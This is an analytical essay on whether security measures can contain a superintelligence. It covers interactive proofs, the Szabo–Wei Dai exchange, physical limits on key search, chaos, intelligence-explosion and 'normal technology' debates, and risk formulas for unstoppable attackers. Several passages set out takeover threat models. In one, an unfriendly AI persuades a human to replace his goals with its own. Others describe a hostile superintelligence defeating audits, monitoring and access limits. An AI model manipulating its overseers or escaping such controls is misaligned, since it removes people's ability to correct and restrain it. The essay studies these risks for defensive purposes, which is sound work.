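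Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier misses the lie only if one of the random numbers is where two lines cross. The probability of this is at most 2 in 101, and the verifier can make it as small as it likes by using a larger clock. But a liar who knew that the first number would be 1 could safely send the constant 2, because *x* + 1 is also 2 when *x* is 1. For a formula with 100 variables, the verifier could never add up all 2^100 cases itself, but it could check the prover's total in about 100 rounds.

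Interactive proofs turned out to be far more powerful than many expected. *Lecture Notes 22*, from Boston University, dates a proof system for counting problems like this one to 13 December 1989 and Adi Shamir's general theorem to 26 December. The theorem, published in full in *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992), establishes exactly what a verifier can check by showing that IP and PSPACE are the same set. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes.

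PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain long board games. Answering one directly might take the verifier longer than the age of the universe, but it can check an answer from a prover it does not trust. The theorem also implies that only questions in PSPACE have interactive proofs, because a computer with polynomial memory can calculate how well the best possible prover would do against a given verifier. A prover might know the answers to harder questions, even ones that no computer can solve, but it could not reliably convince the verifier.

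These results show that some defences work better than others even against an unlimited reasoner. A hidden coin is better than a visible one, and 20 rounds are better than two. But the theorems apply only to a verifier that follows its instructions and receives nothing from the prover except messages. They do not cover a prover that can tamper with the coin or persuade the verifier not to check the answers.

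### Szabo and Wei Dai

In 2012, Wei Dai began *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* with a passage by the computer scientist Nick Szabo. Szabo held that questions about artificial general intelligence and its "goals" were hopelessly vague, and that the only useful questions were about computer security. Some researchers he knew believed they could make computers safe from viruses. He argued that if security against malicious software became as strong as symmetric cryptography, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, the software's intelligence and goals would not matter.

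He based this on *one-way functions*, calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, he wrote, "no computational entity, classical or quantum" can break symmetric ciphers built on them. Szabo thought the real issue was the security of property rights.

Dai had once thought much the same. He and Szabo had both studied computer science at the University of Washington and come up with similar ideas about digital money. Dai began writing Crypto++, a widely used cryptography library, soon after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He hoped better security would help protect people from future entities like the Blight, the novel's hostile superintelligence. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

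The first was that attackers seemed to have the economic advantage in every field of security except cryptography. The virus-safe computing that Szabo had in mind came from a 2004 report about Windows XP, yet in 2012 malicious software still easily infected the latest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which were written specifically for security, had contained flaws that exposed the computers running them. Dai saw little hope that people could defend their property against something smarter than they were.

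Dai's second reason was that security cannot be defined in general without talking about goals. In his example, he lives in an impregnable fortress, and an unfriendly AI sends him a wrong but extremely convincing philosophical argument that leads him to replace his own goals with the AI's. The walls are intact, but it is unclear whether his property rights have survived. The AI might do the same to one of his robot servants, which would still think it was serving him. Dai argued that one cannot say whether he or the robot has been "subverted" without knowing their original goals and what counts as a legitimate change to them. He concluded that fully solving security was not very different from solving Friendliness.

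In a brief reply, Szabo softened his position somewhat. He now called computer security one of the *two* most important things to study. The other was law, which he suspected was the "offensive approach" that Dai was looking for. He argued that no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with law, because millions of people at least as clever as Yudkowsky had developed it over more than a thousand years, and it dealt with real agents with different values every day.

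Szabo still considered "AGI" and "friendliness" vague, infeasible and too anthropomorphic. He thought goals in computers were worth studying only in actual algorithms or precisely defined classes of them. The closest thing to a goal in software engineering was a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true when a program finishes. For example, a sorting program should return the same items it received, in order. Szabo imagined a world in which computers always checked postconditions and other software ignored any program that had violated one.

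Commenters objected to his point about law. A lawyer replied that law is a set of rules about coercion, that the police who apply it care little for its finer points, and that legislators are its "backdoors", since Congress can override almost any rule made by judges. Another commenter noted that the financial industry often outmanoeuvres its regulators and that courts depend on the loyalty of the security forces. This commenter thought civilian control of the army was a better comparison, because there the weaker party has to restrain the stronger, but conceded that the problem would look fairly tractable, even for superhuman systems with alien goals, if laws turned out to be easy to enforce on AI systems.

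### How much of Szabo's claim survives

Taken literally, the claim about "no computational entity" is false. An adversary with unlimited computing power can reverse any one-way function by trying every input, and it can find a short key in the same way. One-way functions provide only computational security, which Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, measures by the work needed to break the cipher. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A quantum computer might also reverse a function that ordinary computers cannot, so Szabo needs functions that resist both.

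The claim looks much stronger against a superintelligence, which would have finite computing power. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A billion machines that each tried a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and the energy required would also limit any physical attacker. If the attacker became a million times faster, the defender could cancel the advantage by adding 20 bits to the key, because 2^20 is about a million, and the longer key would require almost no extra computation to use.

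Dai was right to make an exception for cryptography, because each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and hardly changes the defender's. The accountant has no such advantage, since keeping the cleaner loyal costs more each time the partner raises his offer.

The possibility of a shortcut is a bigger worry than speed. A more intelligent attacker might find one that makes most of the search unnecessary. Human mathematicians haven't found one, but that is only moderate evidence that a much better mathematician couldn't. A defender worried about this can still use a one-time pad for the few messages that matter most, because its secrecy doesn't depend on any unproven assumption that a problem is hard to solve.

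The biggest doubt about Szabo's condition is that whole computers may never become as secure as ciphers. A cipher does one small job, and cryptographers can state in a line what success means. An operating system does thousands of jobs for programs that its owner did not write, and a mistake in any of those jobs may let an attacker in. The flaws in OpenSSL show that good ciphers do not make the software around them secure. Still, Dai's examples from 2012 don't show that defenders must always lose, and programmers can prove some small programs free of certain errors.

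Dai's argument about goals is harder to answer, but it doesn't apply to every protection. Perfect secrecy and the rule that no program may delete the tax file can both be defined without mentioning anyone's goals. For protections like these, Szabo was right that the attacker's goals are irrelevant.

The difficulty begins when we have to protect a person's judgement. If the partner persuades the accountant to hand over the file, somebody has to decide whether the partner gave him a good reason or manipulated him, and encryption can't settle that. Still, "essentially equivalent to solving Friendliness" is too strong, because the accountant could protect himself without any theory of the partner's goals by refusing to speak to him at all. He would lose whatever true and useful things the partner had to say, which is a serious loss if the other party is a machine he built to advise him.

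Szabo's postconditions have the same problem. They work well for a sorting program, but a postcondition for a machine that advises a client whether to settle would have to distinguish advice that serves the client's interests from advice that merely convinces him. Writing such a postcondition requires an account of what the client wants.

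## Physical and practical limits on a superintelligence

An adversary with unlimited computing power is useful for proving theorems, but none will ever exist. A real machine uses energy, gives off heat and often has to wait for things to happen. Physicists can quantify some of these limits, but a limit far above the ability needed to break in doesn't help a defender.

### The energy needed to try every key

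In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Erasing one bit releases at least

*kT* ln 2

joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives the reason. The laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. If a computer resets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what it held before, the record of the old value has to go somewhere. Unless it moves to another part of the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

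Suppose the former partner steals a file encrypted with a 256-bit key and tries all 2^256 keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Assume in his favor that his computer erases only one bit per key and runs at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, since cold lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Each key then takes about 2.6 × 10^−23 joules, and the whole search takes about 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so he would need its entire output for about 2.5 × 10^20 years. On average he would find the key halfway through, which would still take more than 10^20 years of the Sun's output.

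The energy bound protects a shorter key much less. On the same assumptions, trying every 128-bit key takes about 9 × 10^15 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about 100 days. That search is impractical mainly because it takes so many steps.

Even the larger figure depends on what kind of computer the partner has. Lloyd explains that John von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off heat. Only operations that merge different inputs must do so. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses no information, because it can be reversed. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without merging inputs. Such a machine could in principle draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards. In *Re: septillion operations per second*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Goldberg (2001) raised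 this objection to the energy argument in Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*.

In practice, a reversible computer would still make errors, and clearing them would give off heat. The partner's energy use would then depend on the number of errors, which might be far smaller than the number of keys.

A quantum computer also weakens the bound. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from 1996, finds one key among *N* in roughly √*N* steps, so finding a 256-bit key takes about 2^128 steps. Because the steps must run one after another, a million quantum computers working together would finish only a thousand times sooner. The defender can cancel the quantum advantage by doubling the key length.

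### How much a kilogram can compute

Lloyd derives a speed limit that applies to reversible and quantum computers too. An operation has to move a physical system from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, and the minimum is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most

2*E* / π*ħ*

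operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. Splitting the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each processor gets less of the energy.

If one kilogram of matter used all the energy in its mass for computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Confined to a litre, it could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd calls this the "ultimate laptop". Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, and removing its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing bits on its atomic nuclei could perform roughly 10^40 operations a second.

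At one operation per key, the ultimate laptop would take about 7 × 10^18 years to try every 256-bit key. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at the same limit, would take 36 seconds. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but physics alone doesn't guarantee that a 256-bit key is safe from trial and error. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same limit to the whole universe and arrives at a total of around 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. That would be far too few to try every 512-bit key, since there are about 10^154 of them.

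The accountant can therefore buy at least one lock that no burglar could pick by trial and error. If physics limits the skill of the burglar in the earlier example, a lock at least as difficult as that limit will never fail, but an easier lock has no such guarantee, however firmly physicists have established the limit.

For almost every task except key search, the physical limit on computing power is very high. A current AI chip performs about 10^15 or 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. Each of these involves many of Lloyd's elementary operations, but even if it takes a million, ordinary matter could still allow an improvement by a factor of about 10^18. Lloyd's limit rules out infinite computing power, but it allows a machine that can outthink the accountant, his client and everyone they could hire.

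A thief can also avoid the limit. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed at the US National Security Agency. The agency could intercept computers in the mail and plant bugs in them, carry malicious software into isolated networks on USB drives, tap the private cables between data centres and obtain keys by legal order. Gwern concludes that the existence of one-way functions, which Szabo relied on, is often among the least important factors in whether a system is secure.

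### What perfect reasoning cannot predict

Some events are unpredictable even for a machine that reasons without error. Heninger (2023) demonstrates this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. His pinball table has no slope or friction. Three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them for as long as possible.

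If the ball's path is a tiny distance to one side of where the player thinks it is, the ball meets the disk at a slightly different angle because the disk is curved, and the direction of the rebound is off by twice that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. After *N* bounces, the error is at least 5^*N* times its initial size.

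An error of one atom's width, 10^−10 metres, in the ball's initial position grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. The player then can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Better equipment doesn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain when its position is more precise. A superintelligence with excellent cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than a person could, but Heninger argues that it would face the same limit at 12 bounces.

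Extra precision also helps little before that point. A player who can measure to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after three or four bounces, and a machine with a million times the precision can follow it for only eight or nine more.

Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flipper, which keeps it away from the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. Gwern makes the same point with a remark attributed to von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. An attacker who cannot predict how something will behave may still be able to control it.

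Chaos therefore protects a defender mainly where the adversary has no chance to interfere. For example, the client made a one-time pad by flipping coins. The partner can't work out from first principles how the coins landed, and if he wasn't in the room, he couldn't have influenced them. But if he had a camera there, he could have seen how they landed.

### Better software and better data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks how far a machine could improve its predictions by rewriting its own software. He is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that becomes more intelligent and uses the gain to improve itself further. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as

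d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is the machine's intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it and *R* (a separate quantity from the pinball radius) is its resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. If *O* grows in proportion to *I* while *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall notes that *R* might also grow, because a machine would probably find the easy improvements first. If *O* and *R* both rise linearly with *I*, the rate of improvement settles to a constant, and there is no explosion.

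He then looks at prediction, which matters for almost any goal, and finds four ways to get better at it. A machine can do its calculations more accurately, but only until they are perfect. It can do them faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't deliberately improve its *prior*, the beliefs it held before seeing any data, because it would need data to know which beliefs were better. The fourth way, getting better data, has no obvious limit, but the data has to come from outside the machine.

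Benthall says this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion. The argument is strongest against a machine that can change only its own code. One that could rent more computers or read more files would avoid two of the four limits, at least for a while. Nobody knows how far today's systems are from perfect calculation. A machine that improved at a steady pace could also still overtake every human.

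The argument is more useful as advice about defence. Even a machine that reasons perfectly can lack information, as it would if it had a message encrypted with a one-time pad but not the key. Benthall wants people worried about AI to focus on who can store and use data, which in a threat model is a limit on access.

### Waiting for experiments

Some data can only come from experiments, and faster thinking does not shorten the time a patient takes to recover. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cite this limit in arguing that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice, because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays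 wherever progress depends on experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy.

Suppose a project needs *n* rounds of work, each with thinking that takes time *t* and then an experiment that takes time *e*. The project takes *n*(*t* + *e*). If there are ten rounds, and *t* and *e* are six months each, it takes ten years. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need five years to run the experiments.

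The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some can manage after ten or twenty hours. Self-driving cars took two decades because the software learned so little from each mile, a limitation future systems may not share. In the example, a machine that learned enough from each experiment to need three rounds instead of ten would finish in 18 months.

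This is a good answer about *n*, but it doesn't address *e*. A trial that has to show whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, unless the machine can find an equally reliable earlier sign. For a defender, the bigger weakness in the original argument is that much of the delay comes from rules and public caution. A company has to wait for permission to test a drug, but an adversary who didn't care about the victims could skip that step, and one who wanted to steal a tax file might need no new science.

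### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that comparing the intelligence of different species on a single scale makes little sense. They think we should worry instead about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Understanding alone does not provide that ability, just as a burglar who understands every detail of a vault still needs a drill to open it.

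Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, names omnipotence as one of three fallacies behind fears of AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of his argument, describes the other two as the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's and the habit of attributing human goals and an instinct for self-preservation to machines. Much of the difficulty of getting power comes from institutions, and Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AI treat the technology as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve those institutions.

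Mueller is right that superior calculation does not imply unlimited power, but the case for fearing a superintelligence only requires that it get enough power to do great harm. It might get that power from people who find it useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious institutions to adopt AI slowly, and cite hospitals and courts that still rely on simple statistical models. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the pace, and thinks AI is already spreading through medicine and government. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Asking a chatbot for advice gives it far less power than letting it run a ministry would, but each new use can give AI systems more information, more influence over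 decisions or permission to act. A defender can decide how much of each to allow.

The AI Futures authors argue that intelligence can be a vague concept and still allow some clear comparisons. They borrow a joke about size from a 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. A long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person, depending on whether one measures length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger than both. Similarly, they accept that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but think he was obviously cleverer than a tree shrew.

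The two sides also disagree about how far it is possible to exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some tasks contain *irreducible error*, randomness that no amount of skill can remove. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best possible forecaster calls heads every time and is right on 60% of flips. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because the best human forecasters are already close to the limit.

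AI Futures agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. It argues that experts on forecasting would have set the limit at a different level in each generation, first at professional pundits, then at the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and later at teams of those amateurs. It concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most skills. The argument shows that past estimates of the limit were often too low, but it does not show how much higher the real limit is.

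### Finite and still too strong

Gwern's essay addresses a more mathematical argument for a low limit on what a superintelligence could do. Many problems become much harder as they grow. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and each added city multiplies that number. If most real problems are like this, a machine with far more computing power could solve only slightly larger ones, and some critics conclude that the extra power would bring only slightly more benefit.

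The technologist Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to machines that design their successors. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N*². A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, which is only 70% as intelligent as the machine itself. Gwern replies that the machine could do better by copying itself. It could also get more hardware, whereas Naam's calculation holds its resources fixed.

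Gwern then disputes nearly every step of the general argument. The mathematical results usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, and less is often enough in practice. Programmers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An engineer can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

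Small advantages can also matter a great deal. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can become very rich. Gwern adds that software can be copied, so even machines no cleverer than people could transform a society if there were billions of them.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity No Bar to AI* thought Gwern had gone too far, arguing that complexity has plenty of exceptions but is still a decent guide to which problems are hard. This seems right for particular defences. A defender has good grounds for confidence when relying on a problem that is hard on average and has no useful approximate answer, such as breaking a well-designed cipher. Persuading a cleaner to lend out her keys doesn't offer the same protection, because an attacker can succeed with an approximate answer.

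According to Gwern, complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and a machine doesn't have to be omnipotent to be dangerous. Self-improvement might stop at some finite level, but if that level is well above ours, people would still lose control of events.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to manage AI with audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access. The AI Futures Project supports these measures while machines are close to human ability, and in its own scenario mediocre controls give humanity enough time to survive. It doubts that such controls would contain a superintelligence, and it quotes Mickens on the Mossad to explain why. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which programs are on their side, that attackers will spend less than a state would, and that hackers cannot overturn the laws that protect their victims. A hostile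 superintelligence might make all of these assumptions false. Spy agencies, which do face opponents like the Mossad, also check the loyalty of their own staff, and the AI Futures Project thinks the equivalent for AI is to make sure that the machine is not hostile to begin with.

None of this requires an unlimited adversary, so it is harder to dismiss than the version Mueller attacks. Gwern and AI Futures make a good case that no known physical law stops a machine from becoming strong enough to defeat the defences we have now, but they have not shown that it would defeat all of them. Physical limits rule out some attacks, such as finding a 512-bit key by trial and error, and the success of others depends on what the machine can reach. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would get past a particular defence still has to at least outline a plausible route.

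## What happens to risk calculations when the threat has no ceiling

A defender who finds a plausible route past a lock still has to decide how much to spend on closing it. Risk analysts estimate how likely each route is and how much damage it would do, then compare what different defences would save. An attacker without limits can upset this calculation because the chance of stopping him may be zero, or the damage he does may have no upper bound. The second problem is much more serious.

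### Three questions and a formula

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What would the consequences be? The answers form a list, and each line gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*:

*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A guaranteed loss of $100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 million both average $100,000, but a company that can absorb the first might not survive the second. They would instead keep the full list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, or draw a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the full distribution of outcomes.

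Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning is as confident that it will win as they would be of drawing 632 or lower from coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Analysts can therefore assign probabilities to events that have never happened, which anyone estimating the risk from a superintelligence has to do.

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) answers critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear accidents, who objected that no list of scenarios can be complete. The analyst can add a category for all unlisted scenarios and estimate its probability too, using the fact that none of them has happened yet. That fact is useful evidence about a type of reactor that has run for years, but it is very little evidence about an adversary that doesn't exist yet, since we would have seen no attacks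 from it however dangerous it was going to be.

Security analysts often shorten the list to a single product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a method based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists.

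*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) identifies several faults in the formula, including that it ignores correlations between its three terms. Suppose a warehouse holds $10 million of goods half the time and is empty the other half. Thieves who always succeed have a 20% chance of attacking when it is full and never attack when it is empty. On average, the chance of an attack is 10% and the contents are worth $5 million, so the formula gives an expected loss of $500,000. The actual expected loss is $1 million, because the thieves attack only when the warehouse is full.

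### Attackers who read the risk assessment

Cox's more basic objection is that analysts estimate the probability of an intelligent attacker's actions the way they would estimate the probability of a storm. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He picks the third, so the attacks the experts called most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what will work, might copy the experts' judgement and try whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, so a list in random order would have predicted his choice just as well.

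Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, he must choose between attacks A and B, perhaps on two different ports. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

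If the attacker can't learn anything more, he chooses B. Heavy protection of B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, against 480,000 for light protection of both. If he can find out in advance whether B would work, he attacks B when it would, which is 60% of the time, and otherwise tries A. Heavy protection of B still saves an expected 540,000 lives, but light protection of both now saves 576,000. The best defence has changed because the attacker can find out more, even though the defender's information is the same.

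If we give the attacker in this example perfect foresight about both plans, he fails only when neither would work. If the two plans are independent, his chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72%. Foresight raises his chance above 60% but doesn't give him a third plan. Light protection of both targets again saves 576,000 lives, while heavy protection of B saves at most 540,000. The defender can therefore still rank the defences against an attacker who reasons perfectly about the options he has.

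Cox recommends that the defender start by predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence for which that response does the least harm. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox suggest listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender does know and choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss in the worst of those cases.

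This is good advice as long as the defender can keep the list of cases reasonably short. If the list includes an attacker who kills a million people at either port whatever anyone does, the worst case is the same for every defence, and the ranking argument applies to the method.

### An attacker nobody can stop

A hypothetical company has a 10% chance of being attacked each year and would lose $100 million if the attack succeeded. Its current defences fail half the time. It could buy a better barrier that fails only 20% of the time, or support a measure that halves the chance that the attacker exists. The table gives the expected loss per year, first for an ordinary attacker and then for one that no barrier can stop.

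| Measure | Ordinary attacker | Unstoppable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.5 × $100m = $5m | 0.1 × 1 × $100m = $10m |
| Better barrier | 0.1 × 0.2 × $100m = $2m | 0.1 × 1 × $100m = $10m |
| Half the chance that the attacker exists | 0.05 × 0.5 × $100m = $2.5m | 0.05 × 1 × $100m = $5m |

The barrier saves $3 million a year against the ordinary attacker and nothing against the unstoppable one. Halving the chance that the attacker exists saves $2.5 million if he is ordinary and $5 million if he is unstoppable. So a threat model with an unstoppable attacker can't be used to rank barriers, but it can be used to rank measures that act earlier. It can also be used to rank measures that limit the damage afterwards, such as keeping less in the vault, unless the attacker can also make the loss as large as he likes.

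Kaplan and Garrick write that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero. They point out that the ocean is equally dangerous to everyone, but that crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one. An attacker whom no barrier can stop is like an ocean that sinks every ship, where a better ship doesn't reduce the risk but people can still decide not to sail.

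The company won't know which kind of attacker it faces. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker is unstoppable. The barrier saves $3 million × (1 − *q*), and the earlier measure saves $2.5 million × (1 − *q*) + $5 million × *q*. If the two cost the same, the barrier is better only when *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Two people can therefore agree on the method but disagree about what to buy, if one thinks barriers will probably hold a superintelligence and the other gives that only a 50% chance.

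Another advantage of an earlier measure is that an attacker who does not yet exist cannot adapt to it. Cox's objection applies instead to the people who might create the attacker, because they can adapt. For example, a company that can't get permission for a dangerous project in one country may move it to another.

### Losses with no upper bound

So far the loss has been fixed at $100 million. Now suppose it can be any size, and let *L* be the loss in millions of dollars. The chance of losing more than *x* is

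P(*L* > *x*) = 1/*x* for *x* ≥ 1.

The company is certain to lose at least $1 million. It has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million, a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million, and in general a 1/*x* chance of losing more than $*x* million, for any *x* above 1. If *L* is the loss in millions of dollars, the average loss is the integral of P(*L* > *x*) over all *x* from 0 up. The part from 0 to 1 contributes 1, and the part from 1 to *M* contributes ln *M*, which grows without limit as *M* increases, so the average loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite.

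If the loss is capped at *M* million dollars, the average loss is 1 + ln *M* million dollars. A cap of $1 billion gives an average of about $7.9 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion gives $14.8 million, and raising it to $1 million trillion gives $28.6 million. The average grows without limit as the cap rises, because losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase in the cap adds the same amount, about $2.3 million.

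The choice of cap can even decide which defence is better, so an analyst who picks the cap without a good reason may also be choosing the defence without one. For example, one defence halves the chance of every loss, and another prevents all losses up to $20 million but does nothing about larger ones. The second saves ln 20, or about $3.0 million. With a cap of $100 million, the first saves only $2.8 million, so the second is better. With a cap of $1 billion, the first saves about $4.0 million and is better.

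An uncapped loss causes this trouble only when the probability of very large losses falls too slowly to offset their size. If P(*L* > *x*) were 1/*x*² instead, the average would be $2 million, and a cap of $100 million would lower it by only $10,000.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that some real catastrophes may be like this. He calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme events falls more slowly than exponentially as they get more extreme. We have observed few or no such events, so we can't learn much from experience about how likely they are. An estimate should therefore allow for the possibility that they are more common than they appear, which makes the tail fatter.

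Martin Weitzman's example was global warming. He used 22 published studies, with an allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing ground, to estimate about a 5% chance of eventually warming by more than 10°C and about a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". In his model, the expected value of having slightly more to live on after a catastrophe is infinite, so the usual cost-benefit analysis has no finite answer, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

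Weitzman got a finite answer by putting a very large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on saving a life. The results depend heavily on that value, which plays the same role as *M* in the example above and can't be determined from climate data.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail alone is not enough. In his simplified version, α measures how strongly people dislike losing what they live on, and *k* measures how quickly the probability falls as what is left approaches nothing. The expected harm is finite only if

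*k* + 2 − α > 0.

With α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5, the left side is 1 and the harm is finite. With α = 3.5 and *k* = 1, the left side is −0.5 and the harm is infinite. Both the tail and the dislike of ruin have to be strong enough.

Nordhaus also thought it was unrealistic to assume that losing everything is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision has a million zeros after the decimal point. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also found evidence that the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases has an upper limit, and that past economic disasters did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

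The most relevant part of Nordhaus's reply concerns policy. The dismal theorem is about how bad the future might be, but its argument leaves out anything a government could do. Suppose the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth and nothing could deflect them. Their share of the expected loss might be infinite, but it would be the same under every policy, so a government choosing between policies could ignore it and plan for the smaller asteroids it can deflect. Nordhaus calls this "tail irrelevance". The same reasoning applies to an attacker nobody can stop once he exists. The damage he would do is a reason to fund measures that make him less likely to exist, but it should not affect which lock to buy.

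### Pascal's mugging and Pascal's scams

When a possible loss or gain is infinite or enormous, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. In Pascal's original wager, the reward for believing in God is infinite, so believing is worthwhile if there is any chance that God exists. Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) gets the same result with finite numbers. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps increasing the reward until the expected gain exceeds what is in the wallet.

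The trick works only if Pascal's doubts grow more slowly than the promises. Suppose a stranger asks the accountant for $100 and promises to return *B* dollars. If the accountant thinks the chance of being paid is 1/*B*, the offer is worth $1 however large *B* is, so he should keep his $100. This is a sensible way to treat a bare promise, because anyone can name a bigger number. He should still be willing to change his mind if the stranger shows him real evidence. Another reply, similar to Nordhaus's point about ruin, is that no reward or loss has unlimited value.

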